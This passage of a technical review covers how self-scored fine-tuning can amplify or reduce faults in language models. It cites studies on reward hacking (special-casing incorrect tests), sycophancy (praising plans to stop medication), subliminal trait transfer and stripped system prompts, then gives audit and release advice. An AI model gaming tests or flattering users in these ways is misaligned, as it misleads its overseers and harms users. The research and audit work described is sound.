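
Because results varied so much between runs, the paper relies mainly on the share of runs in which a fault declined. This was 72% for emergent misalignment, 63% for reward hacking, 50% for spurious correlation and 25% for sycophancy. The paper gives a total of 602 runs, but its tables add up to 682. The lower figure seems to count 80 runs for ACT and BCT together, while the tables list 80 for each. Some averages also differ between the main text and the appendices. For example, the average reduction in reward hacking from self-refinement is 9.9 points in the main text and 11.6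 in the appendix, apparently because only the main text's figure includes the two 70B runs.

The 63% figure for reward hacking overstates the benefit for a scoring pipeline. ACT and BCT reduced reward hacking in 39 of 40 runs, while the other five methods did so in 72 of 135, about what chance would produce. The sycophancy result doesn't depend on ACT and BCT, since the other five methods reduced sycophancy in only 34 of 134 runs.

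Sycophancy rose by an average of only about 4 points across the five smaller models, and nearly all of that came from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where it rose by 19.8 points. The other four averaged an increase of well under one point. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy fell by 0.2 points. The share of runs can also mislead, because a run with no change counts the same as one where the fault grew, and many of these models already agreed with most wrong answers and had little room to get worse. The risk in fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model is lower than the headline figure suggests, though other such models may not be as well protected as Llama's.

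Model size changed some of the results. In the ten runs on 70B models, reward hacking rose every time, by an average of 23.0 points, and emergent misalignment fell every time, by an average of 22.2 points. Sycophancy rose by 8.2 points on average but fell in four of the runs. Africa and Mani ran each method only once per model at this size.

They suggest that self-training weakens faults that appear erratically and strengthens coherent ones. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacks took many forms. The difference between the 8B and 70B models' answers was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is consistent with the suggestion, but comparing two models doesn't show how stable a fault is within either one.

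Self-training also raised scores on StrongREJECT, a general safety test that measures how far a model complies with harmful requests, where lower scores are safer. The average rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. One of the paper's appendices describes this rise as an improvement, which must be a mistake. Part of the rise may come from models regaining the ability to write useful answers after very narrow training, but an operator would want to know about it either way.

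### Do high scores go with the fault?

Africa and Mani give a condition under which selection by score must strengthen a fault. Let $\eta(s)$ be the share of texts with score $s$ that have the fault. If a pipeline draws $k$ texts for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, $S_{\max}$, then

$$P(\text{fault in the text kept}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(S_{\max})\bigr]$$

Drawing more texts raises the top score, so selection increases the fault if $\eta$ rises with the score and reduces it if $\eta$ falls as the score rises.

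Suppose half of a writer's drafts score 8 and half score 9, and that 20% of the 8s and 40% of the 9s flatter the user, so 30% of all drafts do. The better of two drafts is a 9 three times out of four, so keeping only the better one raises the rate to $0.75 \times 40\% + 0.25 \times 20\% = 35\%$. Keeping the best of four raises it to just under 39%, and a threshold of 9 would raise it to 40%. If the two rates were swapped, keeping the better of two drafts would lower the rate to 25%. The difference between the two rates matters more with preference pairs, because DPO trains on that contrast, and the experiment with section headings showed how much DPO can amplify a small one.

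*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers. The paper also derives a correction, which is the policy closest to the one RLHF usually produces that is no more sycophantic than the starting model.

However, when Africa and Mani sorted candidate answers into ten groups by score, the fault rate usually varied by less than 10 percentage points between groups. For reward hacking in one 70B model, it ranged from 47% to 56%. With so little variation, selecting answers by score can shift the fault rate by a few points at most, which can't explain a fall of 27.7 points.

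One curve did slope, showing less frequent reward hacking among the top-scored answers on the instruction-tuned 8B model. Africa and Mani link this slope to the increase they saw at 70B, but their proposition predicts a decrease, and reward hacking did fall by 14.9 points on the 8B model.

They also varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 when testing reward hacking on the base 8B model. Using one candidate, which leaves nothing to select, gave the best or nearly the best reduction for all three methods they tried. Adding candidates produced no steady trend, and diverse decoding with two candidates increased reward hacking. The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. The table gives a starting rate of 22.78%, but the same model starts at about 76% elsewhere. A related table that also starts at 22.78% lists a reduction of 39.0%, which can't be in percentage points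 because it is more than the starting rate.

If selection isn't responsible, the likely cause is that the training texts as a whole differ from what the model normally writes. The reward hacking results support this, because unscored self-training was more effective at reducing reward hacking than three of the five scored or revised methods.

Africa and Mani argue that scoring and selection do affect sycophancy, because unscored self-training lowered it by 0.7 points while self-refinement raised it by 7.8. But the first figure covers four models and the second covers five, and when the researchers compared matching runs, they found no statistically significant difference between the two methods. Only multi-view was significantly worse than unscored self-training ($p = 0.042$), and because they tested several methods, one result at that level could be chance.

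The argument also conflicts with other results in the paper. The score curves for sycophancy were flat as well, and the two largest increases among the five methods came from self-refinement and self-rewarding, neither of which selected anything. A better explanation may be that the extra steps change the text. A model that already agrees with the user's mistake may agree more warmly when asked to improve its answer. This possibility matters to an operator who trains on revisions, even though there is little evidence for it.

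Sycophancy still rose slightly, by 1.5 points on average, when a separate reward model picked the best of several answers. It fell in only 2 of 20 runs, compared with 6 of 20 under unscored self-training.

Researchers also disagree about which stage of ordinary training makes models sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes sycophancy as often becoming more pronounced after preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it after every training stage of three fully open model families, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, and found that it arose mainly in pretraining and SFT. These findings are compatible, because the first paper's theorem applies only where high reward goes with sycophancy, which may not have been true of the preference data for those three families. But the second result is a reason not to assume that SFT on a log is harmless.

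### Restarting or continuing

A change too small to notice in one round could add up over several. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained models on their predecessors' outputs for many rounds. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They studied seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, a superstitious belief in luck, and a mystical tone they call bliss. They trained a model to show a trait, then had it answer everyday questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and used the answers to train the next model. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each model showed the trait, from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as growing if, in the fourth round or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

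When each round of SFT restarted from the original model, traits mostly faded or stayed level. Larger training sets preserved them better. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss score held roughly steady, and with enough data the bliss trait lasted at least 20 rounds without growing.

The exceptions, in which a trait grew, were hard to reproduce. The belief in luck grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples, but with 26 examples it almost disappeared by the sixth round. When the researchers repeated the exceptions with the same first model and new random seeds, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, but it grew in only 1 of 170 when they also retrained the first model. Some of that decline is regression to the mean, since they had picked these cases because the trait had grown.

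Sycophancy was one of the traits that sometimes grew under SFT. It grew in 5 of 40 repeated runs with the same first model and in none with a retrained first model. The affected models praised plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils, but their answers remained fluent. Hopeless models, by contrast, repeated themselves obviously, which almost any evaluator would penalise.

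The results differed with DPO, which in each round used the latest model's answers as the chosen ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. When training continued from the latest model, the belief in luck and the bliss trait grew reliably across a wide range of settings. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment barely grew. Coherence ratings mostly stayed high, but in one example the researchers examined closely, sentences became much shorter by the fourth round.

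When each round instead restarted from the original model, traits mostly didn't grow. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and the growth stopped after the second round.

A simple model shows why restarting helps. Let $t$ be the strength of a trait above its level in the original model. Suppose one round of DPO adds $g$ times the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. The chosen answers have strength $t$ and the rejected ones have strength zero, so

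$$t_{\text{next}} = t + g\,t \quad\text{(continuing)}, \qquad t_{\text{next}} = g\,t \quad\text{(restarting)}$$

With $t = 10$ and $g = 0.5$, the trait goes to 15, 22.5 and about 34 over three rounds if training continues, and to 5, 2.5 and about 1.3 if it restarts. Any positive $g$ makes the trait grow when training continues, but when it restarts $g$ must be above 1, which takes a lot of training within a single round. That may be why the exception involved the most aggressive settings.

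SFT behaves differently because it has no rejected answers to move away from. At best it copies the previous model, and with few examples it copies imperfectly. Roe and colleagues found that continuing from the latest model made little difference under SFT. They also found no growth from continued training on free-form documents, which they tested on one model.

Roe and colleagues used no scores in their DPO experiment. They always chose the newer model's answers, to represent users who always prefer the latest model. In a self-scored log, both texts in a pair usually come from the same version of the writer, so whether the chosen texts show more of a trait than the rejected ones depends on whether higher scores go with more of it. If they don't, continued training doesn't steadily strengthen the trait. Pairing this round's drafts with those of an earlier model is much closer to the experiment,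 which found that traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model of two rounds before.

The DPO runs didn't include sycophancy, although Roe and colleagues think it could easily grow because users may consistently prefer agreeable answers. All these runs used one 4-billion-parameter model, at most a few hundred pairs per round, and twelve questions to measure each trait. The runs that continued also received more training in total than those that restarted, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the starting point from the effect of the extra training.

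Restarting is still an easy safeguard. An operator can keep the data from every round and train the original model on all of it each time, as Schröder did with Lua programs. The drawback is that restarting also loses any improvement that built up slowly over several rounds, unless the collected data can teach it again in a single training run.

### Instructions missing from the stored prompt

Fine-tuning on a log can also pass on a trait when the prompt stored with a text differs from the one that produced it. In 2025, researchers showed this using GPT-4o-mini and programming problems. Each problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that test as a special case. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and it did so in 28% of its answers.

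The researchers then tried to build a training set without such hacks. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, filtered out any remaining hacks and inspected the result by hand, which left 146 examples. Fine-tuning on these with the original system prompt reduced hacking on new problems of the same kind, but leaving out the system prompt during fine-tuning raised hacking above the untrained model's rate, by nearly as much as ordinary training on nothing but hacks.

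The filter checked the programs but not the reasoning that led to them, which was also in the training examples. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. Some discussed working around the wrong test before reaching an honest solution. Because the system prompt had been removed, nothing in the training examples explained this focus on the tests, so the model learned to focus on them unprompted.

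Readers of the experiment raised several doubts:

- The labels were perfect only for the final programs, since some of the reasoning was openly about passing the tests. Nobody had trained on the programs alone, which would show whether the reasoning carried the effect.
- The judge that identified hacks could have missed some. The researchers had found and removed two or three such cases by hand, and they saw the same effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.
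- The comparison with training on hacks was uneven, because that training kept the system prompt. A model that hacks when told to may have learned only to follow instructions.

The third objection weakens the most striking comparison, but not the finding that removing the prompt reversed the effect of the same 146 examples. All the evidence comes from small programming tasks.

The effect also depended on the model. Training other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers without the system prompt raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked often. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. The difference between models helps to reconcile this experiment with Africa and Mani's, where self-training on average reduced reward hacking in smaller models that started with a hacking rate of about 76%. Training moves a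 model towards the texts it trains on, so a trait should grow if those texts show more of it than the model's usual answers to the stored prompt, and shrink if they show less.

Prompt substitution creates the same mismatch in a writing pipeline. Suppose a revision prompt says "The grader rewards specific figures. Raise the score to at least 8." The operator filters out every revision with an invented figure, then stores the rest with the users' original requests. The remaining texts are accurate, but they may still include forced figures where none are needed, and the model learns to do the same for all users. If the log also stores the writer's reasoning, the model may learn to include the grader in its own reasoning.

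The same mechanism can work in the operator's favour. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (ICML 2026) reverses the contrast between the prompts used to generate answers and those used in training. The model writes its answers under instructions that discourage a fault, and is then trained on those answers with prompts that permit it. This trains the model to behave well even when the prompt allows bad behaviour. The paper reports that the method prevented models from learning four faults that the training scores rewarded, including sycophancy and writing special-case code to pass incorrect tests.

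In the sycophancy experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base for three rounds on answers selected by a score that deliberately rewarded both quality and sycophancy. Using different prompts for writing the answers and training on them reduced sycophancy compared with ordinary training and left quality about the same. In another experiment, on answers that gamed their grading criteria, using the same prompt for both steps increased the gaming even when that prompt discouraged it, so the benefit came from the difference between the prompts.

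Models trained this way sometimes became slightly worse at following instructions, perhaps because the training showed them answers that ignored what the prompt allowed or requested. In an experiment on deception, the researchers later found that part of the benefit came from a technical side effect of the training algorithm, and that irrelevant prompts worked about as well as relevant ones.

It matters which instructions a pipeline leaves out of its stored prompts, because fine-tuning should teach the model to follow them by default. This is useful if the missing instruction is "Correct the user's factual errors", but if it is "Make the grader happy", the model should learn to please the grader without being told to. A script that strips all system prompts from a log removes both kinds of instruction.

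### Traits with no visible sign

A careful reader could have found the suspicious reasoning in the programming experiment, but some traits leave nothing in the text to find. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass a trait to another model through text unrelated to that trait, which they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up, in which a teacher model is told that it is obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trained on those numbers sometimes shows a fondness for cats too, although cats never appear in the data. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model.

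A filter that removes every text about cats would remove nothing here. The effect doesn't always occur. Africa and Mani tried to include it as a fifth fault but dropped it because fewer than a fifth of their 25 attempts produced a measurable preference. The 2026 paper's title gives LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model through a small adapter, as the cause. If that is right, an operator who uses LoRA to save money could still see the effect.

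A judge's scores may also pass on its traits to the model trained on them. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a student model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a biased judge picked the better one. When the bias came only from the judge's system prompt and the judge compared the answers in writing, training on its choices had no significant effect. When the judge had acquired the bias in an earlier round of training, the student moved towards the judge's preference, though the results are preliminary.

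*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied a judge made from the student's own base model, with an added preference for one animal. Training penalised answers that named any of the study's animals, yet the paper reports that the preference still passed to the student through the judge's scores. To separate this effect from the ordinary effects of training, the researchers compared each run with a matching run under a judge that preferred a different animal. They also distinguish a shift in the student's underlying preference from a change in its answers, so transfer in their sense doesn't always mean visibly different behaviour.

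These experiments resemble a self-scoring pipeline in that the writer and the evaluator share a base model. If they also have the same weights and neither has a special persona, the evaluator has no separate trait to pass on. The risk is greater when an operator has fine-tuned the evaluator on other data, because the writer could then pick up habits from it that appear in neither the criteria nor the texts.

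## Checking the data and the trained model

If the same evaluator labels the training data and judges the trained model, its errors affect both steps, and the results can't reveal them. An operator therefore needs other judges before and after training, such as people, scripts that check facts, or an evaluator from another model family.

### Labelling a sample of pairs

After removing ineligible records, the operator can draw a random sample of pairs at each score gap, with at most one pair per request. Raters see the request and both texts in random order, without scores or any sign of which text is the revision. Their rate of agreement with the evaluator is an estimate of how often its order is right. Estimating a share $p$ to within $m$ at 95% confidence takes about

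$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

pairs. If the evaluator is right about 80% of the time, 246 pairs give an estimate of 80% plus or minus 5 points, and 62 pairs give plus or minus 10. Each score gap needs its own sample, so three gaps take about 740 pairs.

Suppose the 3,300 pairs in the earlier example include 2,000 with a two-point gap and 1,300 with wider gaps, and raters agree with the evaluator on 74% of the first group and 90% of the second. Weighted by size, about 80% of the pairs in the file are in the right order. If agreement on the two-point pairs were close to 50%, the operator should drop them or have a different evaluator rescore them.

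Raters make mistakes too, so a good evaluator's raw agreement with them understates its accuracy. If raters pick the better text 85% of the time, the evaluator does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on 71% of pairs ($0.85 \times 0.80 + 0.15 \times 0.20$).

Using several raters per pair helps, and it seems to help more in the test set than in the training set. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes the development of 15 versions of Meta's character chatbots, reports an experiment in which three annotators labelled each pair. When measured against one randomly chosen label per pair, a reward model's accuracy barely changed with training, going from 59.0% to between 58.9% and 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it rose from 66.8% to about 71%. Reward models trained on single labels did about as well as those trained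 on unanimous ones. Unanimous pairs are probably easier than average, though, so accuracy on them will overstate accuracy on the whole file.

### Style and the mix of requests

A script can compare chosen and rejected texts for length, headings, lists and stock phrases. If the evaluator chose the longer text in 80% of pairs but raters preferred it in only 55%, DPO will probably teach the model to write longer texts whether or not readers want them. Nie and colleagues made such comparisons and filtered out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis.

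The stored prompts need the same check. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text given to their reward model, yet the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute the rise to the model imitating emojis in earlier turns of the conversations.

The operator should also compare the mix of request types in the training file with the mix in real traffic, because selecting examples by score can badly distort the training mix. When Nie and colleagues selected the prompts with the lowest average reward to find difficult ones, they got four times too many romantic and role-play conversations, because long conversations scored lower regardless of difficulty.

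Making all types equally common can also be a mistake. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) trained a model to perform the next step in a support agent's work, such as clicking a button or sending a message. At all five training set sizes they tried, the model was less accurate when each type of action was equally common than when it was trained on a natural sample. With 64,000 examples, accuracy was 69.3% for the balanced set and 71.2% for the natural one. It is safer to start with a training set that matches real traffic, with a cap on near-copies.

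### Testing on new requests

The test requests should come from a later period than the training data or from different users, because a random split of rows would put near-copies of the same request in both sets. Splitting by time also shows whether a result holds up as requests change. One of Nie and colleagues' reward models was 72.5% accurate on preference data from its last training period, September 2024, but 56% to 58% accurate on three later batches. An evaluator that passed an audit may therefore need another a few months later.

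The old and new models each answer every test request once, and raters choose between the answers without knowing which model wrote them. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability takes about 780 comparisons.

Both models must answer the same requests. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of an earlier and a later version of written audit rules at the courier SF Express. Accuracy seemed to fall from 81.1% to 77.3%, but the two figures came from different test sets. The later rules scored 79.6% on the first set, so more than half of the apparent fall came from changing the test.

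Scripts can check dates, names and phone numbers in a much larger sample than people can read. The test set should also include some requests in which the user makes a mistake, since sycophancy can grow without lowering the score. User reactions are another outside source of feedback. However, Nie and colleagues found that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model tuned to earn thumbs-ups could learn to flatter.

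### When the score rises and preference doesn't

Suppose a letter-writing service trains its writing model on drafts scored by its own evaluator. On 400 new requests, the average evaluator score rises from 7.4 to 8.1. The evaluator gives one extra point to any letter that ends with a summary, and the share of letters with a summary has risen from 20% to 90%, which accounts for the whole 0.7-point rise. Raters prefer the new letters in 196 of 400 comparisons, or 49%, so the model has learned to score higher without writing better letters for readers.

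A higher score after training shows only that the model learned from the labels, which happens whether they are right or wrong. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) calls a filter gameable if an easy change to a program raises the program's score without changing its behavior. Adding randomly chosen images raised one visual judge's art score, even though the judge scored the same picture almost identically each time. An operator can run a similar test by adding a summary or a heading to 100 logged texts and scoring them again. If the scores rise but raters see no improvement, training is likely to make that feature more common.

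An outside check can also be too weak to tell texts apart. In the same study, 887 of 888 generated programs could be built, but only 73 of those passed a strict test of whether they launched properly.

Version 12 of Meta's chatbot improved on a reward model's scores for user conversations, but engagement fell. The reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on those conversations, above the usual 50% to 65%. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was 43.7%. In a seven-day randomised test, engagement among people who used the chatbot fell by 2.9%, and the share of people using it hardly changed. Emoji use had also jumped. Nie and colleagues now treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

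That limit is based mainly on one failure with one reward model, which was trained on human preferences rather than the chatbot's own scores. Engagement is also a poor substitute for quality in a letter or a report. More generally, an unusually large rise in the score is suspicious, especially when it appears on only one set of requests.

### Did the scores contribute anything?

A trained model can beat the untrained one for reasons unrelated to the scores. Five comparisons help to separate the causes.

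| Compare the trained model with | What a better result would show |
|---|---|
| The untrained model | Training helped, for whatever reason |
| SFT on unfiltered outputs | The score threshold helped |
| DPO on the same pairs in random order | The preference labels helped |
| DPO with the revision always chosen | The scores helped beyond showing which text came second |
| The untrained model with its revision step | Training can replace the extra calls |

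Training on unfiltered outputs is an important control because it can improve a model by itself. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) cites an earlier method that improved code generation by training a model on its own unchecked outputs. If a model trained on high-scoring texts wins 57% of comparisons with the untrained model, and one trained on unfiltered texts wins 56%, filtering by score has added very little.

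The control run needs the same requests, number of rows and training steps as the main run. For each request in the SFT file, the operator can pick one of the logged texts at random, whatever its score. Sampling from the whole log instead would also change the mix of requests, so the comparison would combine the effect of that change with the effect of selecting by score. If a request has only one logged text, the random pick would be the same text as in the main run, so the operator would have to draw extra drafts for it.

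Randomly ordered pairs, like those in Stranges and Yang's control, give DPO no consistent preference to learn. Always choosing the revision is a harder control to beat. If this works as well as choosing by score, the scores added nothing to the training data, though the evaluator's comments may have helped produce better revisions.

In the example of 10,000 runs, the pipeline made 10,000 drafts, 6,000 revisions and 16,000 evaluations, a total of 32,000 calls. A trained model that needs no revision step makes only 10,000 calls, which saves $220 per 10,000 requests at one cent per call. If training and testing cost $4,400, the savings cover that after 200,000 requests, provided that the trained model's first drafts are as good as the old pipeline's final texts. A service that expects fewer requests would do better to keep the revision step, which also avoids the risks of changing the model.

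### Pioneer Agent

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Fastino Labs that repeatedly retrains small models on production logs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 directing the work. The corrected outputs came from an outside source: a judge model, a human reviewer or a dataset's known answers. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 also wrote reasoning for some training examples. The results therefore provide evidence about managing a training loop, but little about what a model can learn from its own scores.

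The system groups failed records by cause and marks each group as either fixable by training or due to something else, such as a badly designed prompt. It then writes new inputs to confirm that the deployed model has the suspected weakness. The training set combines corrected failures, contrastive pairs and a sample of the old training data to help preserve existing skills. A contrastive pair here is two similar inputs that need different answers, such as a request to translate a sentence and a request to change an app's language. Both go into SFT as ordinary examples, unlike the two texts in a preference pair.

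Each round restarts from the base model. By default, the system accepts a new version only if it scores at least 96% on the failure set and gets no more than two previously correct answers wrong on a separate sample. The new version must also stay within that limit on the previous round's test set. If the new version fails any of these checks, the system returns to the last good version. Claude may lower the 96% target if it judges the remaining failures unfixable, so the target is a weaker safeguard than a fixed rule.

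Atreja and colleagues tested the system on simulated logs with a growing share of harmful records, such as math problems reworded so that they no longer matched the recorded answer. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K.

| Training data | Harmful records in new logs | Retraining on everything | Pioneer Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean start | 0% | 71.6% | 75.9% |
| After stage 1 | 15% | 62.6% | 77.6% |
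| After stage 2 | 25% | 63.3% | 79.1% |
| After stage 3 | 40% | 64.7% | 81.2% |

The comparison favours Pioneer Agent, which could train twice per stage and discard a bad result, so its plotted line couldn't go down. The alternative trained once per stage and always deployed the outcome. The simulation also gave the alternative wrong corrections for about half of the harmful records.

A second experiment is more informative because it gave every method correct labels. The untrained model scored 56.6% on 572 test problems. Retraining on everything raised the score to 64.4%, training on clean data alone raised it to 71.2%, and Pioneer Agent raised it to 72.2%. Removing harmful records evidently matters a lot. Pioneer Agent's lead over clean data alone is about six answers, which could easily be due to chance.

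In a deployment-style test on CLINC150, where a model sorts user requests into 30 types, the original model got 2,546 of 2,999 requests right. Retraining on 1,254 examples fixed 450 of the 453 failures and kept 197 of 198 previously correct answers. When the system added 17 training examples aimed at two of the remaining errors, the model's score on the failures fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, and the system went back to the earlier version.

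Atreja and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all requests and the second covers only the earlier failures, whose corrected versions were also in the training set. The result shows that the model learned the corrections, but testing whether it improved in general would require new requests. Reported costs for the system's runs ranged from $3.48 to $54.98, so a proper test with human raters could well cost more than the training.

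### Two customer-service deployments

In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) got a modest gain from DPO on a small, carefully reviewed dataset. Their customer-service system for a financial platform chooses a help article, asks a question or passes the user to a person. They replayed old conversations, found wrong decisions, and built 117 preference pairs that people and AI reviewed. The pairs included cases where the model should have asked a question and cases where it should have answered. With only the decision model changed, the system handled 181 of 200 held-out conversations correctly, up from 173.

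Wu and colleagues don't claim that the gain of eight conversations is statistically significant. They also don't report how many conversations improved and how many got worse. The gain would be convincing if eight improved and none got worse, but much less so if 20 improved and 12 got worse. After launch, reviewers found 89.52% of the new system's conversations correct, compared with 79.00% for the older system. That comparison is between two whole systems with different users, so it can't isolate the effect of DPO.

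Borovkov and colleagues found that training with DPO lowered accuracy from 76.03% to 69.97%, even though their labels came from people. Whenever a support agent rejected the model's suggestion and did something else, the agent's action became the chosen answer and the suggestion became the rejected one. APO, the method D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had introduced, lowered accuracy to 68.73%.

An audit of the data could have found the likely causes. The researchers estimated that 37.2% of the rejected suggestions were acceptable, and agents had often changed only the tone or added an optional check. All the pairs came from cases where an agent had stepped in, so the mix of cases differed from normal traffic. Some types of action were preferred so often that the model could satisfy many pairs by choosing those types more.

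SFT on the same kind of corrections worked better when they were mixed with ordinary records. Adding 40,000 corrections to 170,000 ordinary examples raised accuracy on previously rejected cases from 14.88% to 25.72%, and accuracy on ordinary cases barely changed. The deployed system, which used SFT and passed uncertain decisions to a person, reduced agents' working time per customer by 39% in a randomised test with about 15,500 customers in each group. Blind reviewers found no significant change in quality. Writing was the hardest part of the job to automate, and agents accepted only 51% of the model's messages, compared with at least 85% of its clicks, transfers and chat closures.

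### Release and rollback

An operator should write down the rule for releasing the model before seeing the results. If the model is meant to write better texts, a reasonable rule is that the whole 95% interval for its win rate among human raters must lie above 50%, and that it must not do clearly worse on factual checks or on any major type of request. A model meant only to save calls could pass if its first drafts are nearly as good as the old pipeline's final texts, for example if the whole interval lies above 45%.

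A limit on new errors has to account for the sample size. Pioneer Agent's one new error in 198 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8%. At that rate, there would be roughly 70 new errors among the 2,546 requests the old model had handled correctly.

Testing many versions on the same requests also makes the top-scoring one look better than it is. With 400 comparisons each, the top scorer among ten equally good models will appear almost 4 points better than it is, on average. The operator can use one test set to choose a version and a second, unused one to decide whether to release it.

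The first release can go to a small share of users. Nie and colleagues usually gave the new and old versions 10% of traffic each for a week. Borovkov and colleagues monitor each type of request separately and automatically return a type to human control if its results get worse. A writing service could send those requests back to the old model and its revision step, but it would have to keep the old weights, prompts and evaluator version working after the new model goes live.
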